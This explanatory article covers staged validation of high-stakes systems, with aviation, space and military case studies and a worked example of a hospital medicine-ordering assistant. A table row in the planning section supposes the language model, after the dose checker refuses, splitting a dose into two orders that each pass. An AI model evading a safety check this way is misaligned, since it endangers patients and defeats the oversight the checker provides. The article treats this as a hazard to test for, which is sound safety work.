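# Staged validation of high-stakes systems: finding emergent properties before deployment

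## What emergent properties are and why systems are tested in stages

Staged validation is a way of testing a complex system in steps before anyone depends on it. Engineers test the parts separately, then test how they work together, then run the complete system under controlled conditions, and finally give it to real users in a setting close to real life. Builders of aircraft, spacecraft, weapons and large software systems have worked roughly like this for decades. Their main reason is that some important properties of a system, good and bad, do not exist until its parts are put together. Engineers call these emergent properties, although philosophers use the term for a much stronger claim.

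### Emergent properties

An emergent property is a property of an assembled system that no component has on its own. Controlled flight is a standard example, since neither a wing nor an engine can fly by itself. *Emergence*, an entry by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues in an online reference work for systems engineers, explains that to achieve controlled flight, a designer has to consider the wings, control system and propulsion together, along with how they connect to one another and to the rest of the aircraft.

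Traffic is a more familiar example. In *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, Axelsson (2022) treats traffic flow on a set of roads as emergent. It depends on the speed and route each driver chooses, but no single car has a flow. Inspecting every car in a city for roadworthiness would not show whether the ring road will jam at rush hour.

The weight of a system, by contrast, is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they are arranged, so a builder can find it by weighing the parts and adding. Properties such as a vehicle's centre of gravity fall between weight and traffic, because the arrangement matters but a drawing and a short calculation still give the answer. For this reason, Axelsson suggests treating emergence as a matter of degree and asking how hard a property is to deduce from the parts.

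An emergent property need not be surprising. The designers of an aeroplane intend it to fly, and people generally build systems to produce effects that the parts lack. The trouble comes from properties that nobody designed in. Adcock and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, a cascade of shutdowns that they trace to the design of the power system as a whole. Axelsson points out that surprise also depends on the observer, since a phenomenon that astonishes one team may be familiar to another that has met it before or read about it.

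The philosophical claim is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces its most developed early form to C. D. Broad, who held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of an emergent whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Philosophers now call this kind of view strong emergence, and they still dispute whether it has any instances. Axelsson mentions the philosopher David Chalmers, who accepts exactly one, consciousness.

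Testing does not depend on how that dispute comes out. Two software modules may interact badly in a way that anyone with full knowledge of both could have deduced, and the fault can still reach the customer because nobody did the deduction. Axelsson makes a similar point from the side of the budget. If a simulation would take too long, or if nobody can establish the state of a very large number of elements, engineers have to study the property at the level of the whole system, just as they would if it were irreducible. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Adcock and colleagues use "strong emergence" for behaviour that nobody expected until a simulation, a test or real operation revealed it. That is ordinary surprise, and has little to do with Broad.)

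### Verification and validation

Engineers check separately whether a finished product meets its specification, which is called verification, and whether it is fit for its use, which is called validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that the product satisfies each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The standard for validation is the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system. Validation tests are run in realistic or simulated conditions to establish whether typical users can work with the product.

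Verification and validation may use the same methods. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration for both, but the tester compares the results with different things. An infusion pump that delivers every programmed dose within the required tolerance passes verification. If tired nurses regularly enter doses in the wrong units because of the screen layout, the pump fails validation. Further checks against the original requirements won't reveal this problem unless those requirements cover the screen.

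NASA allows for validation in every phase of development, not only at the end, using models where the product does not exist yet. It suggests that a project's success may relate to how often and how diligently its engineers validate early on, while changing direction is still affordable. The phrase "staged validation" is therefore a little loose, because it covers a sequence that begins with verification and then mixes verification and validation.

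### The four stages

Component verification checks each part on its own against its specification. Integration testing joins parts a few at a time and tests how they interact. System testing runs the complete system under conditions the testers control. Operational testing runs the complete system with representative users in realistic conditions, before full deployment. Between stages there is a gate, a decision point with criteria for proceeding, repeating the stage or stopping.

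The sequence has two main sources. One is the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of a development project. Down the left side, engineers break the requirements for the whole system into specifications for smaller and smaller parts. Up the right side, they reassemble the parts and test each level against the specifications written at the same level on the left. Hughes Aircraft drew an early version around 1982 while preparing a bid for a new American air traffic control system, largely to show how it would find hidden software defects. German and American engineers developed the idea independently later in the decade. NASA likewise applies verification to any element within the system structure, so a valve and a whole spacecraft must each meet their own requirements.

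Staged testing also has military origins. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally divided testing into developmental and operational phases. Developmental testing covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software, and establishes whether the aircraft is safe to fly and meets the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in the environment where they will use it. The first three stages correspond roughly to developmental testing and the fourth to operational testing. For aircraft, the two phases have not overlapped. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. The study concludes that this division has worked well for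 some 70 years but fails for AI software, which it was not designed for and which needs retraining and retesting as conditions change.

### The argument for staging

The case for testing in this order rests on four premises.

1. Some properties that matter exist only after assembly, and some only once users and surroundings are present.
2. When engineers add parts gradually, they can trace a new fault to what they have just added.
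3. A fault that comes to light early costs less to fix and endangers fewer people.
4. Nobody should rely on a system further than the evidence for it reaches.

Emergent properties are a reason to test the whole system, but they don't by themselves require testing in stages, since a team could simply assemble everything and switch it on. Teams start small so that they can trace problems to their source and find them early. The rule about reliance is why the last step is a limited trial instead of a launch.

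The first three premises are empirical, so evidence could count against them for a particular kind of system. The rule about reliance is a norm, so researchers can measure whether people follow it but can't refute it by measurement.

There is little doubt that emergent properties exist, but it is unclear how often tests of the parts miss an important one. The evidence is mostly cases and expert judgement. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, argues that self-driving vehicles which each drive correctly can still cause bottlenecks, and even compromise their own safety, if engineers integrate them carelessly. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, give a similar warning about AI systems that separate teams develop and test in isolation but that later interact in the field. NASA tells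 its engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" of a reused part when they move it into a different system. None of these sources gives a rate. The concern also carries less weight when a system is composable, meaning that engineers can work out its behaviour from its parts and their specified interactions, because testing the whole then mostly confirms a calculation.

Testing in stages plausibly makes failures easier to trace. If a system worked until the team connected one more unit, that unit and its connections are the first places to look for the cause, which is why the usual advice is to join parts a few at a time. But a new unit can also trigger a hidden defect in a part that has already passed its tests.

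The claim about cost has the most data behind it, but the data support it less strongly than its reputation suggests. NASA's *Cost Effectiveness Considerations* gives the standard view that late fixes cost considerably more. It includes a chart in which a project has spent about 15% of its money by the end of design but has committed about 75% of its life-cycle cost. NASA presents these numbers as an example and expects them to vary, and they describe committed spending rather than the cost of repairing a fault.

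Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the effect in records of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence for it. They set a high bar for "very much" harder, requiring the effort in a later phase to exceed the total for all earlier phases. But they also report that in the overwhelming majority of their results, the time to resolve an issue did not rise significantly at all. They traced nearly all the citations for the traditional view to a single 1981 textbook and its related works, and the textbook's curve for large projects drew on data from four companies in the 1970s. Later figures vary widely. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM put the cost of fixing a defect after delivery at 137 and 117 times the early cost on large projects, though without raw data that anyone could check. At NASA's Johnson centre,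 certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

This does not refute the premise. All 171 projects used the same development method, the Team Software Process, which came from the employer of two of the study's authors. Menzies and colleagues reply that the method mainly gives teams a better way to log their work, so it is unlikely to have removed a large effect. That may be true, but projects that log their work carefully may be unusual in other ways. Software is also easier to change than a turbine housing, so a result about code is weak evidence about hardware. The study does establish that a software team cannot simply count on the savings to pay for the extra stages.

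The premise's claim about danger is better supported, and it is the one that matters for a high-stakes system. A brake controller that fails on a test bench puts almost nobody at risk, but the same fault in ten thousand cars puts many people at risk, even if the repair is the same one line of code. The danger can therefore justify staging without the claim about cost, provided the tests themselves keep that danger contained.

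### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the usual starting point for the literature on reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

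Reliance on a system can go wrong in two ways. With over-reliance, people trust a system to do more than it can. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. With under-reliance, people refuse help they could safely have used, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Under-reliance rarely makes the news, but a test programme that leaves users suspicious of a sound system has still failed.

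Lee and See compare trust with a system's true capabilities. The people who approve a deployment can't see those directly and have only a record of tests. In practice, then, calibrated trust means reliance that matches what the tests show a system can do under the conditions in which it was tested. Those conditions are easy to forget, and the history of the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, shows the harm that can result.

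*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for military testers, describes how the Patriot missile system shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before the war, the Army's tests of the Patriot against aircraft amounted to a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated trajectories. The war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that had never come up in testing. The Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. In both cases the operators had the time and the means to recognize that the target wasn't a missile and stop the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system when they should have questioned it. Razin and Alexander stress that many factors contributed.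 Still, confidence in the Patriot came largely from its success against missiles, which was not evidence that it could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

Lee and See say that trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes between a system's separate functions and modes, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates levels of capability. These concepts apply to reviewers at a gate as much as to operators. If a review board would feel equally confident after a good result and a mediocre one, its trust has poor resolution and it has learned nothing from the stage. The board also should not aim for as much trust as possible. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors generally want this, but that testers should measure both how far people trust a system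 and how far it deserves that trust.

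## Planning which properties to look for at each stage

The Patriot's pre-war tests covered friendly aircraft so little that no reading of the results, however careful, could have made up for it. A planner can reduce the risk of such gaps by listing the losses to prevent, working out which unsafe interactions could cause them, and assigning each interaction to a stage. The planner then decides the criteria, instruments and conditions for each stage, and the argument that the results will have to support.

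Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for ordering medicines. A language model reads a patient's notes and proposes an order. A separate program, the dose checker, compares the dose with limits for the patient's age, weight and kidney function. An interface writes the order into the patient record as pending, and it becomes active when a pharmacist approves it. A nurse then gives the drug.

### From losses to unsafe interactions

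System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from losses and works back to the interactions behind them. Older methods mostly look for parts that fail and chains of such failures. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When a ferry carrying the cars moved, the devices disabled them, and ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

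The method has four steps. In the first, stakeholders name the losses they cannot accept, such as the death or injury of a patient. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment and that the designers can do something about. One hazard for the hospital is that an active order would give a patient a harmful dose. Another is that a patient has no active order for a drug they urgently need. If a team omits this second hazard, it may build an assistant that prevents harmful doses by blocking nearly every order. "The language model makes something up" is not a hazard, because it describes a cause in one part of the system, and focusing on one cause this early makes others easier to miss. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint, for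 example that every active order must be safe for the patient it names.

In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. Each controller, human or machine, issues commands, receives feedback, and has a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls. The pharmacist controls orders by approving or rejecting them, and the feedback is whatever appears on the screen. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a fault. If the safe dose depends on kidney function and the screen leaves out the kidney result, the pharmacist has to approve or reject the order without the information needed to judge the dose.

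The third step takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, which look like this in the hospital:

- **Not giving the command:** the pharmacist does not approve an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis.
- **Giving it:** the pharmacist approves an order for a thousand times the intended dose.
- **Giving it too early, too late or out of order:** the pharmacist approves an order before the morning's kidney results arrive.
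- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long:** this doesn't apply to an approval, which is a single act, but it would apply to an infusion that a nurse leaves running.

Every entry has to include the context, since approving an order is dangerous only in some circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Even if they are, a committee could still miss some of the contexts.

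The fourth step builds loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or how a safe command could go wrong after it is issued. Suppose the model proposes 125 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug, and the checker finds the dose acceptable. The interface copies the number but drops the unit, and the dose field in the record assumes milligrams. The pharmacist, with forty orders waiting, sees that the checker has passed this one and approves it. The pharmacist's process model is wrong because it assumes the checker examined the order on the screen, when it examined one a thousand times smaller. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes such as "unit error", because the danger often comes from several causes combined. This step is also the hardest to do systematically. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure, partly to help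 beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario the traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They are advocates of the method, and much of the evidence they point to comes from workshops devoted to it. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives a more concrete example, an analysis done before the July 2023 test of a large uncrewed aircraft flown by machine-learning agents. The mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews had already finished, but the analysis found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Some of the issues concerned the handover between human and machine, where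 the procedures were ambiguous and the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might itself have been unsafe. A fresh team of experts using another method might also have found many of these issues, so the case is better evidence for doing another systematic review than for STPA's superiority.

The same guidebook lists two limitations of STPA. The quality of the results varies widely with the skill of the analysts, and the method does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas distrust early probability estimates. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A hospital with a limited budget still has to prioritize its scenarios, and it can at least rank them by the severity of the loss each one could lead to.

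Sources also disagree somewhat about how much work STPA takes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive and treats that labour as the main obstacle to wider use. The paper presents a tool in which a language model helps with the analysis, then applies STPA to tools of that kind. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. A hospital that drafts its hazard list with such a tool therefore needs to check the tool as well.

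### Giving each property a stage

The planner can also use a loss scenario to decide when to test for it. The earliest possible stage is the one that first brings together all the parts, people and conditions in the scenario. Testing later exposes more people to the fault. Testing earlier is worse in one respect, because the test cannot fail and the team may count it as a pass. In a silent trial, for instance, the assistant runs on live patients' data, and staff record its output without acting on it. Such a trial can reveal bad proposals but not careless approvals, since no approval has any effect.

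For the hospital assistant, the assignments might look like this:

| Property | Earliest stage | What has to be present |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a dose above the limit for a child's weight | Component verification | The checker and a list of test doses |
| The model proposes a drug that the notes list as an allergy | Component verification | The model and prepared patient notes |
| A dose in micrograms reaches the record as milligrams | Integration testing | The checker, the interface and the record's own dose field |
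| A slow reply from the record makes the interface send an order twice | Integration testing | The interface and a record system that responds late |
| After a refusal, the model splits the dose into two orders that each pass | Integration testing | The model and the checker, with refusals going back to the model |
| An order becomes active although a newer kidney result has made its dose unsafe | System testing | The whole chain, with realistic delays |
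| Pharmacists approve orders without reading them under heavy load | Operational testing | Working pharmacists, a real queue and weeks of mostly correct orders |
| Doctors write shorter notes because the assistant seems to cope, and its proposals get worse | Operational testing | Doctors who have come to rely on the assistant |

Choosing the stage at which to look for a property is sometimes a judgement call. Pharmacists could take part in a simulated ward during system testing, which might give an early hint of careless approval. But people tend to read more carefully when they know they are in an exercise, and the habit of trusting the checker takes time to form, so the absence of careless approval in the simulation would be weak evidence that it won't occur in real use.

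The table gives the earliest stage to look for each property, but the property may also appear at later stages. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense calls integration testing "necessary but not sufficient" for finding out how the parts of an autonomous system will work together in the field. The unit mismatch could return during operational testing if the hospital updates its record system halfway through.

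Engineers usually record these assignments in a verification matrix. O'Reilly's *Verification, Validation, and Testing of Engineered Systems* explains that the matrix lists the method, the stage in the system's life, and the procedure for checking each requirement. A checklist in the Aerospace Corporation's *Requirements Development* adds that the record must account for requirements that a lower-level test has already satisfied. If the hospital's system testers skip dose limits because the checker's developers already tested them, the matrix should point to that result so that a reviewer can see whether it still applies.

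### When a hazard has no stage

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was supposed to slow its final descent with engines and shut them off on touchdown. Sensitive sensors in the legs told the software when it had landed. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals, and although engineers expected this, Leveson and Thomas report that nobody had put it in the software requirements. One possible reason is that the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. (Investigators had to infer this, because the lander sent back no data during its descent.)

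In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws the accident as a single control loop in which leg vibration caused a misleading touchdown signal, and the landing software then treated the craft as already on the ground and issued an unsafe command to disable the thrusters. Separate tests can miss this hazard, because software that ignores the noise problem can pass every test based on requirements that omit it, and legs that unfold properly can pass an unfolding test. The fault appears when testers deploy the legs while the landing software is reading the sensors, and they have no reason to insist on that combination unless they have listed the hazard.

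In the hospital, the unit mismatch could go undetected even though everyone has heard of unit errors. The checker's developers test that it converts units correctly. The interface team confirms that every number arrives unchanged. The system testers prepare thirty patients, all on drugs measured in milligrams, and the operational testers assume that a pharmacist would notice. Each group can reasonably think that the problem belongs to someone else. The gap would be hard to overlook if the matrix had a row reading "a dose in micrograms reaches the record as the same dose", with the stage and the responsible person left blank.

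However, a matrix can only expose gaps among the hazards somebody has listed, and the Polar Lander's noise problem would have had no row. Starting from losses helps, because an analyst who has never heard of leg vibration can still write down "the engines stop while the lander is in the air" and then ask what could make the software register a landing before it happens. The list will still be incomplete. When a later stage turns up a new hazard, the planner should add a row and ask whether an earlier stage could have caught it, because similar hazards may have been missed in the same way.

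### Criteria, instruments and conditions

Entry criteria are the conditions that must hold before a stage begins, and exit criteria are the results the stage must produce before it can end. For integration testing at the hospital, an entry criterion might be that the checker has passed its own tests in the version the hospital intends to use. An exit criterion might be that orders in every unit the pharmacy uses reach the record unchanged, even when the record responds slowly. The number of orders needed to show this is a statistical question, and what to do about a result that narrowly misses the criterion is decided at the gate.

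The team should write these criteria before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold the system happens to meet. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, recommends that the people who wrote the requirements help define the objectives, success criteria and environment of each check, so that the customer can agree to them well in advance.

Learned models make this harder. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) identifies a persistent difficulty in knowing which requirements to test a model against on its own and which to test once it is part of a larger system. "Proposes good orders" is too vague to be much of a requirement, but the hazard list gives the hospital something more definite, such as never proposing a drug that the notes record as an allergy.

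A single pass rate is also a poor criterion for a learned model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and probably by different methods. Traditional test designs sample selected conditions and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. A learned model's output may change sharply after a tiny change in the input, so bad failures can lie between the sampled points. The guidebook recommends looking for these failures with adversarial searches, in which each result guides the next test. If 98% of the assistant's proposals are acceptable, the other 2% could be clumsy wording or fatal overdoses. The hospital therefore needs one limit for ordinary errors and a much stricter rule for errors that could kill.

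Instruments need to be planned early because someone has to build them. To detect pharmacists approving orders without reading them, the hospital would want to log how long each order stays on the screen and whether the pharmacist opens the relevant test results. To find the unit mismatch, it needs a copy of each message from both sides of the interface. If the developers learn this only in the week before the trial, the trial will probably start without the instruments.

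Test conditions can mislead even when the equipment is authentic. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the certified aircraft used the same pedals. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. A simulated ward with no ringing telephones may affect pharmacists' behavior in ways that are just as hard to predict.

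Tests can also create hazards. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, which could substitute a better-placed missile, fired a live one. Leveson and Thomas recommend applying STPA to the test programme as well. If the hospital plants false orders to see whether pharmacists notice them, it has to make sure that no planted order can reach a nurse.

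### Writing the assurance case before the tests

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. The Department of Defense's September guidebook describes building one by stating the main claim, breaking it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support, and recording "defeaters", the challenges that could undermine the argument. The guidebook recommends developing the case alongside the system.

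The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant will not increase serious medication harm on two named wards compared with the current ordering process. This claim would rest on others: that the checker refuses dangerous doses, that orders reach the record unchanged, and that pharmacists catch most of the wrong orders that get through. Naming the wards limits the claim to what the evidence supports, as calibrated trust requires.

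Writing this down before the tests shows which claims have no test, and which tests support no claim and could perhaps be dropped. It can also expose a weak argument while there is still time to design a test for it. For example, if the checker and the pharmacist each miss one dangerous order in a hundred, together they miss one in ten thousand if their errors are independent, but as many as one in a hundred if pharmacists approve orders because the checker passed them. That reliance is a defeater for the argument the hospital might want to make, that the two are independent safeguards. To address it, the hospital has to measure how often pharmacists catch errors that the checker has already missed, which testing each safeguard alone doesn't show.

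Assurance cases take a lot of work, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that it is hard to assess how much confidence a complete case deserves. A neat diagram can make a weak argument look strong. The list of defeaters may be the most informative part for a reviewer, because when a case lists none, usually nobody has looked for any.

### A series of stages or continuous testing

A plan like this depends on the system staying the same through all the stages, but the hospital's language model may change. If the supplier replaces it every two months and the four stages take eight months, the hospital will never finish testing the version it is using.

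This is one reason the Department of Defense, in its February guidebook, urges a move from serial, event-based testing to continuous testing that begins in early research and goes on after a system enters service. It argues that early involvement lets testers find problems sooner, and that systems that keep learning need repeated validation. The National Academies committee likewise concludes that AI needs far closer and more continuous cooperation among designers, testers and users, and warns that treating AI requirements like those for traditional hardware will probably cause unnecessary delays.

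Running the stages in a strict series has advantages that are easy to lose. The results apply to a known version of the system, and no patient depends on the assistant until the earlier stages have gone well. Testers who are somewhat independent of the developers may also find it easier to report bad news. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the speed of testing conflicts with its quality. It also acknowledges that it may be optimistic to expect contractor tests, developmental tests, operational tests and operator training to merge efficiently, and that contracts and current policy can hinder this. Its recommended process still moves from isolated components to assemblies and then complete platforms, with repeated cycles inside "a larger, more linear process".

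So the two sides disagree more about terms than about practice. Advocates of continuous testing mainly want testing to start earlier, happen more often and never quite stop. The strongest reason for testing in a series of stages is to control the order in which people are exposed to the system, and frequent testing still allows that. The Australian government's guidance for its agencies, *Evaluate*, combines the two approaches. Agencies test an AI system continuously throughout its life, but they also hold a formal testing phase on a fixed version and use the results to decide whether to deploy it.

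The hospital could likewise rerun its component and integration tests automatically whenever anything changes, and send only fixed versions to the wards. It can't rerun the tests of pharmacists' and doctors' habits after every change, because those habits take weeks to form. The plan therefore has to list in advance which changes invalidate which results. Keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest helps, since the Department of Defense allows lighter testing for changes to non-critical software when the two are properly isolated. A new format for the pharmacy's monthly statistics might qualify for this lighter testing.

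A new language model would not, even if it did better on every component test, because pharmacists who see fewer errors may start to check less. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, addresses a related hazard with the constraint that if a model's capabilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Here, that could mean limiting a new model to a silent trial, or to a short list of low-risk drugs, until the hospital has retested how carefully the pharmacists read.

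## Component verification: testing each part alone

Component verification replaces everything the part will later connect to with test inputs. For the hospital's dose checker, a test program supplies a drug, a dose, a weight and a kidney result, then compares the checker's reply with the correct one. A team can run more of these tests in an afternoon than a ward would write prescriptions in a year, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to supply.

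### The order of work

The team first freezes the version. For the dose checker, that means recording the program, its table of dose limits and the software libraries it runs on. For the language model, it also means recording the exact release, the standing instructions the hospital gives it and the setting that controls how random its output is. A change to any of these can invalidate the results.

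Next the team writes down the conditions the part's inputs must meet (its assumptions) and what will be true of its outputs when they do (its guarantees). Testers check the guarantees across the whole range of allowed inputs, especially at the edges, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "at most". Then they break the assumptions on purpose to see how the part fails.

| The dose checker | Tests within the range | Probes beyond it |
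|---|---|---|
| Assumes a weight in kilograms, from 0.5 to 250 | 0.5, 0.6, 70, 249 and 250 | A blank, a zero, a weight in pounds |
| Assumes that every dose has a unit | Every unit the pharmacy uses | A missing or misspelt unit |
| Assumes a kidney result less than 24 hours old | Results from one minute and 23 hours ago | A three-day-old result, or none |
| Guarantees to refuse any dose above the limit | Doses just below, at and just above each limit | A dose too large for the program's number format |
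| Guarantees a reply within two seconds | The load in the busiest normal hour | Five times that load |

For most of these probes, the best outcome is a refusal with a clear reason, but the weight in pounds is harder to catch. If a 70-kilogram patient's weight is entered as 154 pounds, the checker accepts 154 as kilograms because it is within the permitted range, and allows more than twice the safe dose. The checker can't detect the mistake from the number alone, so the team has to record the unit of weight as an assumption that some other part must ensure. The integration testers, who look for interface faults, should start with entries like this one.

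The next team most needs to know the part's version, the range that was tested, how the part behaves beyond that range, and which assumptions it cannot check for itself, so the record needs to include these details along with the pass result.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and supplies the data the main computer uses to steer. Its design came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software.

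Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the countdown could restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment. This feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. While running, the alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to an integer format with a fixed upper limit.

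The developers had considered this danger. They found seven variables whose conversion might cause an error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to hold down the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but it builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the number in the backup unit exceeded its limit. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That rule makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault and the other unit is healthy. But the active unit was running the same software on the same flight, and it failed a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation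 that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so testers who worked from the specification had no reason to include it. Engineers could have run such a test by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault, and simulations using the real trajectory reproduced the fault after the accident.

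The software depended on horizontal velocity staying low for the first 40 seconds, but an engineer on Ariane 5 was unlikely to come across this assumption. The source code contained no direct reference to the reasoning behind it, and the volume of project documents hid that reasoning from outside reviewers. The unit's specification did not mention the limit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted it to be mandatory to state such limits for every mission-critical device. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and giving the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code.

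The missing declaration also weakened the later simulations of the complete flight, in which engineers replaced the real units with software stand-ins. The inquiry accepted their technical reasons, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests and service on Ariane 4 had already validated the unit. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats the accident as a case study in system engineering, whereas the inquiry attributed it to specification and design errors in the software. The two descriptions are compatible, because the supplier followed a specification that omitted Ariane 5's flight trajectory.

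### Proof and sampling

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input its assumptions allow. The dose checker is a good candidate because it is small, its rules are exact, and one missed combination of weight, dose and kidney function could kill someone. For simpler properties, the team can test every combination of inputs instead. With 300 drugs, eight units and five routes of administration, there are 12,000 combinations, which a computer can run overnight. Proof is harder to justify for code that changes every week, or for a property that nobody can state exactly, such as whether a warning is clear.

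A proof also guarantees its result only under its assumptions. A proof that Ariane's alignment software never exceeded its limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory would have remained valid when Ariane 5 launched, but it could have helped only if someone had compared its assumptions with the new flight.

Nobody can prove that the language model will always write a suitable order, because nobody can define exactly what a suitable order is for every possible set of notes. Testers have to check a sample of cases instead. The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components and recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests. It regards AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software, which standard methods cover. The hospital can use that difference by relying on the checker for its strongest guarantees. A proof about the checker would cover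 excessive doses, but not a correct dose of the wrong drug.

### Testing a learned model

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), separates testing a model from integrating it into a system. It still uses the needs of the system and its mission to guide what testers measure. The hospital's hazard list already includes those needs, but a benchmark the supplier advertises may not cover them.

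The basic test uses held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. The team should split cases by patient, since a model trained on a patient's notes from Monday may do misleadingly well on that patient's notes from Tuesday. If the hospital bought the model from a vendor, it may not know what the training data contained, so recent, unpublished notes are the safest choice for testing.

An average can hide poor performance on a group of patients as well as a rare fatal error. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, warn that overall accuracy can obscure differences between subgroups, and can even rise while accuracy falls within the subgroups, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the old model is right for 96% of adults and 86% of children, and half of its test patients are children. It scores 91% overall. The new model is worse for both groups, at 95% for adults and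 80% for children, but it scores 93.5% overall if only a tenth of its test patients are children. Reporting each group separately solves this, although someone still has to choose the groups. In driving, the relevant group may be the few objects that the car is about to hit. *EPSM* (2025) reports object-detection scores that averaged above 0.95 even though the detector missed some highly critical objects.

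Robustness tests alter the input in ways that should not change the answer, such as a typing error or a new order of paragraphs, and in ways that should, such as a newly recorded allergy. The team needs both kinds, because a model that ignored half the notes would look stable if tested only with the first.

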